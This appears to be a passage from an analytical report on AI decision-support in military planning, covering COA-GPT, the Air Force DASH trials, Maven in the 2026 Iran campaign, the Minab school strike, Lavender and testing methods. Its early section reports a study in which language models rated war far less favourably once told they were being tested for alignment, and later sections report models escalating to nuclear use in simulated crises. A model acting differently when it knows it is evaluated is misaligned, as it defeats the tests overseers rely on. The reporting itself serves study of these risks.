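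Under this scheme, destroying ten enemy units and losing six friendly ones scores 40 points, the same as destroying four and losing none. Few commanders would consider those results equally good. If each lost unit subtracted 20 points instead of 10, the first result would score minus 20. Equal weights are a reasonable default for an experiment, but a headquarters that kept them would be letting a programmer decide how many friendly losses to accept for each enemy unit destroyed.

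An officer can at least read and change these weights, because they are written down. A language model has no such list, so researchers can only infer how it weighs each factor from its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, did this for 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and other recent ones. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin set five factors to high or low (the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost), and each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on those of the other three.

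Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Willingness to start the war fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian victims counted for more.

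The prompt was much less detailed than any a staff would use, and the added sentence was unusually direct. Still, if an army measures a model's priorities in an announced test, the model may show different priorities in actual use.

### Optimisation, simulation and text

Software can produce courses of action in three main ways.

| Method | What people must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Options, constraints and a score | Ignores anything missing from the formula |
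| Simulation | A model of the terrain, both forces and the enemy's behaviour | Can favour plans that beat only the modelled enemy |
| Language model | A written description of the mission and forces | Offers no guarantee that a plan is feasible or the best available |

Optimisation suits problems that people can state completely, such as which aircraft should attack which target. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten aircraft with ten targets, and a standard algorithm finds the highest-scoring one almost instantly. But if the input data omits the fact that one aircraft's sensor doesn't work through cloud, the algorithm may assign that aircraft a target on a cloudy day.

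A simulation runs a plan many times and shows how the results vary. It can reveal problems that a simple formula misses, such as two columns needing the same bridge at the same time. Simulating the enemy is difficult, and a plan that works against stationary defenders may fail badly against an enemy who counter-attacks. In the COA-GPT experiment, the enemy's ground units went to fixed defensive positions and fired at whatever came within range, while its aviation flew a fixed patrol route. Goecks and Waytowich call this model of the enemy simplistic and plan to replace it with one that captures an enemy commander's intentions.

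Language models are the most flexible of the three. Goecks and Waytowich gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a written mission, a description of four bridges, the position of every unit on both sides and a few extracts from doctrine. The model had to order each friendly unit either to move to a point, fighting anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. It produced plans within seconds, whereas an earlier method that learned by trial and error had needed 112,000 simulated battles before it could play the same scenario.

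The researchers then gave the model two rounds of feedback, using the same wording each time. They told it first to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and then to assign one bridge to the scouts and send the remaining ground units in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. They tested five plans from each version, ten times each, in a modified copy of the strategy game StarCraft II. The best version scored higher than the earlier AI methods and 3.4% lower than a human expert. The feedback contained a good deal of tactical thinking, so the people who wrote it deserve part of the credit for that result.

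COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the earlier methods did, and the human expert lost the fewest. One likely reason is that COA-GPT's units had to follow their first order for the whole battle, whereas the expert could redirect units at any moment. If the scoring rule had penalised losses more heavily, the gap between COA-GPT and the expert would probably have been much wider than 3.4%.

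Kodikar wants planning software to work more like a chess engine. Staffs usually predict the enemy's behaviour from templates based on enemy doctrine, and he worries that they will be surprised if the enemy departs from it. A chess engine considers more than one opening, and he recommends that planning software similarly keep every possible enemy course of action and reassess them as the battle develops.

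His criticism of templates is sound, but the comparison with chess is limited. The rules of chess give an engine every legal move and define a win. Planning software can work only with the enemy actions that somebody has described to it, and the two sides may not agree on what winning means. A longer list of enemy replies would still help the divisions Harrell describes, which often sent plans on for targeting without playing them through.

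### Language models in staff work

Kodikar also proposes using language models as soon as an order arrives from higher headquarters. A model would interpret the order, draft a warning order for subordinate units and record the commander's initial guidance. Later it would answer questions such as which enemy reserves could interfere with a given plan, where and how soon. The Indian Army's EKAM already offers some simpler functions of this kind, and Sarvam's models may eventually offer more.

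A request in such a system typically passes through four steps. Suppose an officer asks whether the northern vessel can reach the freighter by two o'clock, and wants a draft order if it can.

In retrieval, the software searches the headquarters' documents and passes the most relevant extracts to the model. This makes invented details less common because the model can draw on actual documents. However, the search may return yesterday's fuel report instead of today's because today's refers to the vessel by number rather than name. It may also miss a maintenance note that limits the vessel to 12 knots. The answer would then be wrong even though it cites a genuine document, and nothing in it would show that the note exists.

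A language model drafts text by predicting which words are likely to come next. If the documents it is given don't contain the radio frequency for the boarding party, the model may invent a plausible one. Such inventions are called hallucinations. The draft can also leave out conditions, so that "board if the master consents" becomes "board".

**Tool calls.** The model can call other programs to do calculations, which is safer than having it generate the result itself, but it has to enter the right figures. A vessel 60 nautical miles away needs three hours at 20 knots. If the model enters 60 kilometres, a route calculator will correctly return about an hour and 37 minutes for that distance, and the officer will see a precise but wrong travel time from a reliable program.

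Ordinary software can compare every number, name and identifier in a draft with the database. Even careful people need such checks. Goecks and Waytowich published a prompt that includes a sample plan for the model to copy, in which a command for an aviation unit has an infantry unit's identification number. A short program would catch that mistake and another in the same plan, a command that is not on the list of permitted ones.

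Prose is harder to check. A second language model can compare each sentence with the sources, but it will probably miss an error caused by incomplete extracts if it receives the same extracts. Kodikar points out that the step-by-step reasoning some models display can also be flawed, so reading it does not replace checking the facts.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is no sentence to check. A fixed form would help more than a better-written summary. If the form requires an entry for fuel, maintenance, weather, neighbouring units and legal restrictions, even if only to note that there is no current information, a missing maintenance note at least leaves a visible gap.

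### The U.S. Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested machine-made recommendations in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams, most of them from companies, spent a couple of weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight.

| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
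| DASH-1 | Deciding which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decision time fell seven-fold | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with people, but not every plan was workable |
| DASH-3 | Planning courses of action across several domains | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans workable, against 48% of people's |

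*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the design of the first trial. Battle managers worked through a combat scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made them seven times faster.

Officials gave quite different accounts of the second trial. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme and has no connection with the language model of that name, warned that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).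 He described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also noted the contrast between his assessment and the press release.

Both accounts could be accurate. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The U.S. Department of War reported that in one case 70% of the recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to over 90%. At a 70% rate, 90 of 300 solutions would be invalid. A human team that wrote three plans with the same error rate would produce about one bad plan, and its members would probably remember why they had doubts about it. An officer who spent one minute on each of the 300 solutions would need five hours, which would cancel out the time saved.

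In the third trial, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans. The Air Force compared its best tool with typical human performance, so the average for all the tools may well have been lower.

Colonel John Ohlund, who was by then leading the trials, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan for other domains too, and one had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people under pressure forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated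 the written guidance into a form its software could use, which a wartime headquarters would seldom have anyone free to do.

The simulation also did not fully include weather, which matters given the errors in the second trial. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, so a plan with the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions might have passed as valid. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations. This is encouraging, but the term does not usually cover choosing a real sensor that is unsuited to the conditions.

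None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her assessment is a better guide to the tools' present value than the 97% figure. A rough plan produced in under a minute is useful if an experienced officer has time to correct it.

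### Project Odin

The U.S. Army's Project Odin monitors the plan that a unit is already carrying out. Lafontaine (2025), in *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2*, describes it as a set of applications that track unit locations, sensor coverage, fuel, maintenance, ammunition, weather and terrain. Its developers also want it to predict the enemy's actions. They built a first version within a year of a request in July 2022 and have since tried it with units in several exercises. Odin is meant to use the shared data in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command system.

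In July 2025, the parts that monitor a plan were ready for soldiers to use in experiments, but the part that generates courses of action was still in research. It is meant to continuously compare planned actions with the available forces, the environment and the enemy's position, and to recommend changes. Major Aaron Phillips, who used Odin in a training rotation, said it relieved staff of tracking current and past actions so they could focus on the next one.

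This is a sensible order of development. If a plan assumes 20 serviceable tanks and only 12 remain, software can raise an alert without predicting anyone's intentions. But the Army's claim that Odin cuts the work to "a fraction of the time" comes from the project's leader, and Lafontaine gives no measurements to support it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the research on what language models recommend in a conflict uses simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the escalation as sudden and following no reliable pattern.

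The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their answers changed with the framing of the scenario and did not reflect meaningful differences between opponents. These early results are now mainly of historical interest because much newer models have replaced those tested.

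In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

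At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 made an extreme choice that a rule simulating accidents then escalated to full-scale war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended play. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that safety training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled it out. This explanation is tentative because there were so few games, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed.

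The games also tested the models' forecasts. In open-ended games, their predictions of the opponent's next move were fairly accurate, with an average error of 85 to 149 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000. Under deadlines, some predictions failed badly. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly ahead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Forecasts based on an enemy's past behaviour are least reliable when the enemy has a new reason to act differently, and commanders may want forecasts most at such times.

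### Does behaviour in a game predict advice?

Critics can fairly object that a model in a game is playing a part. Payne gave the leaders in his scenarios personalities, told some of them that the opportunity might not come again, and set conditions for winning. A model told to play a reckless leader is following instructions when it acts recklessly. Headquarters staff would more often ask a model to compare routes or summarise reports, and officers would read its answer before anyone acted on it. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial.

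The study by Jensen and colleagues partly supports this objection. It asked eight models to recommend an action to a state instead of playing its leader, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to crisis questions. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games. A game gives a model many chances to use them, but that explains only part of the difference. Even at 2% a turn, a model would use them in about 28% of games of average length. The scenarios also differed, so comparing the studies can't show how much of the difference is due to role-play, but the setting clearly matters a great deal.

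The reply is that headquarters also have deadlines, and officers who phrase questions differently. If a deadline in the scenario or one sentence in the prompt can change a model's choice, an army needs evidence that its own software is more consistent. Even as advisers, the models still recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model.

Payne's 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a staff assistant would recommend escalation. But his results, together with Chupilkin's, make it unsafe to assume that a model that seems restrained in one setting will stay restrained in another.

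### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues also measured how consistently each model answered the same prompt. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied by changing the country and adding sentences about the threat. This produced 9,514 prompts. The researchers gave each one to every model five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

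Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Developers can turn the randomness down, but the officer would then see the same one of several possible answers every time and might mistake repetition for certainty. Asking the model several times and showing how the answers split would be more informative. Agreement alone is not reassuring, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

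The country receiving advice affected the answers more than the added sentences did. On average across the eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with about 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. India was among the three lowest. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan threatens early use to deter a conventional attack. An Indian officer who asked a model how Pakistan might respond would still need to know whether the answer reflected current intelligence or Pakistan's general reputation in the training data.

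The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether experts would agree more often than the models did. Its multiple-choice format also left no way to ask for more information, which is one of the best answers a staff officer can give. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 40 of 136 responses, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

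The 136 tactical scenarios in *WARBENCH* (2026), drawn from wars since 1945, are closer to most staff work than nuclear crises are. The paper tested nine leading models and found severe gaps in their abilities, especially under the constraints of real deployment. The models' training data may have included accounts of some of these wars, which would tend to raise their scores. The paper warns that a model that does well in a data centre with perfect information may fail on the smaller computers that forces carry into combat.

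## What exercises and wars have shown

Combat exposes decision-support software to outdated records, broken connections and tired users, which most experiments leave out. American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System against Iran in 2026, and Ukraine and Israel have used their own systems in long wars. Most public information about these systems comes from the officials who run them, the companies that sell them, or journalists' anonymous sources.

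### Maven in exercises

Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one map. Its maker, Palantir, has shown it drawing on more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. It proposes a weapon for each target. The targeting request then goes up the chain of command for approval, and analysts can later record the damage in the same system.

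*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, is the most detailed public account of the Maven Smart System's development. The corps developed its version through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, so soldiers regularly tried new features and reported what failed.

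Probasco reports that the corps performed as well as the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell widely considered the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco extrapolate from this comparison to air planning.

This comparison sets a cell fighting a war in 2003 against a corps running exercises. The study does not define the performance that the corps matched, and gives no error rate for either group. The two headcounts may also cover different work, because company engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises and it is unclear whether the 20 include any of them. The saving in staff may therefore be well below a hundredfold. A large saving is still believable, because the software replaced manual work at every stage from collecting data to matching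 munitions.

Probasco wanted the study to explain how the Pentagon got the software built, not to measure the software. She left out operational details and did not attribute quotations to the people her team interviewed.

Army leaders hope that Maven will allow 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets that people dismiss as well as those they choose. If 20 people shared those decisions and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This goal is different from Vice Admiral Whitworth of NGA's claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

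The study's most encouraging finding is that soldiers noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate. Such vigilance matters because Maven's accuracy at recognising objects was about 60% overall but fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Soldiers with developers beside them are better placed to notice such a drop than a headquarters that receives only the finished target list.

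### From one corps to NATO and the whole U.S. military

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 without holding a competition. It completed the purchase six months after stating the requirement, one of the fastest purchases in the alliance's history, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA). A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries, but did not explain in the published remarks how it had been proven.

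NATO staff then had to learn to use Maven Smart System. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes an August 2025 training event for the people who direct the alliance's exercises. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley, a NATO officer, as saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." His remark is more informative than the word "proven" because NATO, as the buyer, has little reason to understate the system's value.

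In a letter of 9 March 2026, US Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. The letter also moved oversight of Maven from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025.

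The number of Maven users doubled in the same year, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines have also replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. These user numbers are good evidence that the software is useful for some tasks, but they combine Marines who file routine reports with officers who pick targets.

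### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026, and Pentagon officials have publicly confirmed that they used Maven in it. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Terrill reports that defence officials say the military used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said it also helped choose the weapons.

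These figures count strikes in which Maven played some part. They do not show how many targets American forces would have hit without it, or how many of the sites were what planners believed them to be. The word "identify" may also overstate Maven's role, because CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Many of the sites were probably in American databases long before Maven processed them.

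Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. The public accounts don't establish whether Claude proposed targets or only ranked those that people had chosen, which would be a much smaller role.

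The most specific claim about saving time comes from logistics. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, placed data scientists beside its operations staff and built about 33 applications in two weeks. One summarised the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four to five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* took these figures from an interview with the command's chief data and AI officer and found no independent confirmation of them.

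The claim is plausible, since the summary mostly gathers facts that the command's own units already hold. About half the applications were still in use months later, a respectable share for prototypes that developers had to deliver within 24 hours. But the official gave no figure for how often a 15-second summary leaves out something that a person would have included.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 people dead, 120 of them children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

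The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. The explanations below therefore come largely from unnamed people.

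Their accounts agree that the basic error was in the target database, which still listed the school as a military site. Satellite images from 2013 show the school inside the base's compound, but by 2016 it had a fence and its own entrance. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the database planners use to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

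Commanders did receive a more general warning. According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), three people told CNN that the targeting platform flagged records as years out of date and that commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. The analyst's note, which never reached them, described what had changed. The alert showed only that the record was old, and if much of the list carried the same alert, it gave them little reason to stop at this site.

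Checking the records would have been slow but perhaps feasible. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Washington Post, as cited by Military Times. If an analyst needed an hour to compare each site with recent images, 1,000 sites would take 125 eight-hour shifts. CNN's sources said analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed ones like the school largely unverified.

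Sources disagree about whether AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that people were responsible. The Straits Times reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, investigators found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

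These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to correct the record, and software that uses records without checking them passes errors on faster. A paper target list drawn from the same database would have contained the same school, but a slower process might have left time for somebody to look at a new photograph.

| Claim about the campaign | Who makes it | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. forces used Maven | Named Pentagon officials | Confirmed |
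| Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley, by name | Official claim, without supporting data |
| Humans made the final decisions | Cooper, by name | Official claim, without supporting records |
| Outdated data led to the school strike | Unnamed officials | Investigation unpublished |
| Commanders set warnings aside | Three unnamed people | Central Command declined to comment |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials | Investigation unpublished |

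Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes could help. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software should compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag any discrepancies for a person to review. The school at Minab had its own website, so such a check would have had a good chance of finding it.

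### Next Generation Command and Control

The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control system is meant to hold all of a division's information, from fuel stocks to artillery requests, in one place and to supply Project Odin with data. The technology company Anduril leads the team that built the main prototype, and Palantir supplies part of the software that stores and shares the data.

In September 2025 the 4th Infantry Division, based at Fort Carson in Colorado, began testing the prototype in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. In the first, soldiers used it to send fire missions to howitzer crews, who fired live rounds. Later exercises added more functions and units. As in Scarlet Dragon, developers could fix faults between exercises instead of waiting years for a single large test. The Army's public accounts mostly describe what the division managed to do with the software. They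 do not seem to compare the division with one using the older tools, or to count wrong decisions.

Just before the first exercise, an Army technology official warned in an internal memo dated 5 September 2025 that the prototype posed a "very high risk". Reuters reported the memo in October. The official wrote that the Army could not control who saw which data, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

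The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the review had helped the Army sort and fix the vulnerabilities. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's reply is reasonable, since early prototypes have flaws and security reviews exist to find them, but outsiders have only the Army's and the companies' word that the flaws were fixed.

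These weaknesses could affect decisions as well as secrecy. An undetected intruder might change a unit's recorded position or ammunition stock, and every application that shares the data would then use the false information. The Army evidently thinks it can manage the risk. On 5 October 2026 Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion for the system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

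### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine has had to maintain a shared picture of the battlefield while Russia attacks the network that carries it. Ukraine's Delta system collects reports from drone crews, sensors, satellites and frontline units, and displays them on a digital map that soldiers can open on a laptop, tablet or phone. When a drone crew marks a vehicle, a nearby artillery unit can see the mark without waiting for the report to pass up one chain of command and down another.

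Russian missiles could destroy a data centre in Ukraine, so the government decided in February 2023 to let Delta run on cloud servers abroad. That protects the stored data, but a unit whose connection is jammed still cannot see new reports or send its own. Its map then becomes outdated, and two units may be using different maps without knowing it.

Attackers have also targeted the users. In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that somebody had used a compromised defence ministry e-mail account to tell Delta users to update their security certificates. The link in the message installed malware that stole files and browser data. A stolen login is especially dangerous in a system like Delta, because an account that lets a front-line unit see its neighbours' reports could also show an intruder where those neighbours are. Restricting each account to one area reduces the damage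 but hides reports that a unit might need.

Ukrainian developers are more cautious than some of their foreign admirers about letting software pick out targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He was talking about drones, not Delta, and he is only one manufacturer, with his own products to sell. Still, his remark suggests that much of Delta's value comes from passing on what people have seen, which is simpler than recognising camouflaged targets.

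### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

The dispute over Israeli software in Gaza concerns two programs. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites as targets. The Israeli military says it quickly extracts intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human analyst, with the aim that the recommendation and the analyst's own identification match completely. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the software had generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year there. These figures don't measure the quality of the targets.

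The allegations about Lavender are more serious because the system marks people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The military approved wide use of the list after a manual check of several hundred names found about 90% of them correct. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

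If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have had little or no connection to a militant group. For a sample of 300 names, the margin of sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The definition of "militant" is a bigger problem. One of Abraham's sources said that developers had used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, so a name could count as correct without belonging to a fighter.

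Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or a week's work for five people. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours. A military that wanted to use the whole list quickly would have had a strong incentive to keep each review close to 20 seconds.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It told The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

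Some of this disagreement may be about words, since a program that cross-references sources could also give each person a score. The dispute over 20-second reviews is factual, and records of when analysts opened and approved each name would largely settle it, but the military has not released any. The six officers' accounts deserve weight because some of the officers took part in the practices they describe, and because anonymous testimony is often the only kind available during a war. But such testimony can't establish how typical those practices were across units or over time.

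### Why speed is easier to show than judgement

In all of these cases, the evidence for faster or cheaper processing is stronger than the evidence for better decisions. Software can record how long each step takes, so a headquarters can measure on the same day how much time it saved. Judging a decision requires finding out what was at the site and estimating what would have happened under a different choice. Armed forces usually classify what they find at the site and seldom attempt the estimate.

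The wartime evidence also lacks comparison groups. The Air Force's DASH trials compared people with and without software, but only in simulation. No commander at war would deny half the staff a useful tool for an experiment, but a force could compare units that received the software early with similar units that received it later. The accounts of Maven, Delta and the Israeli programs contain no such comparison, and neither do India's claims about Operation Sindoor.

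The sources' interests make the gap harder to fill. Pentagon officials were asking Congress for money for secure computing when they praised Maven, Palantir sells it, and former officers may want to protect a programme they helped to build. Critics have interests too, because an error attributed to AI attracts more attention than one caused by a neglected database. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are therefore stronger evidence. These include the Army's security memo and Stanley's admission that the Pentagon is "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture.

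Supporters of the software can reply that speed is sometimes part of a good decision, but it matters much more for mobile targets than for buildings. A mobile missile launcher may drive off while staff check the coordinates. Commanders may want to hit many buildings at once for surprise, but they can usually check such a list before the war starts. The Pentagon's counts combine the two kinds of target, so they don't show whether the speed was needed.

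The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets also comes without an error rate, the number that would matter most for judging it. If planners had misidentified 0.1% of the targets, 13 sites would have been wrong, and at 5% the total would have been 650. Nothing the Pentagon has published lets an outsider tell which rate is closer to the truth.

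## Testing whether the software works

Finding the error rate for the 13,000 targets in Iran would require comparing what planners believed about each site with what was there. Before a system enters service, testers can make a similar comparison on cases whose answers they already know. Their aim is to validate the system, which means showing that it is fit for its intended use in the conditions where people will use it, and a high score on a set of photographs is only a small part of that.

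### Four levels of evidence

The most detailed public rules come from the US Department of Defense. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which testers try out a system under realistic conditions. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development.

Testers start with the model alone, on data it has not seen. The manual calls for two test sets. Developers and testers share the first, so that both measure the model in the same way. Testers keep the second secret, because developers who can see the test images tend to keep adjusting the model until it does well on them. The secret set must also include faulty inputs and examples unlike the training data, to reveal some of the effects of distribution shift.

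Next, testers examine the assembled system, in which the model depends on sensors, fusion software, databases and a display. Reports may arrive late or twice. Engineers may also have compressed the model to fit a ship's computer. Compression can change the model's answers, so the manual tells testers to consider it too. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the problem at Minab, where an analyst's note about the school was stored in a tool with no link to the target database.

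The manual's third level of testing adds the users, to check whether they can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A navy could give two groups of watchkeepers the same recorded traffic, one group with the software and one without, and plant a few errors in the software's output to see how many the users catch.

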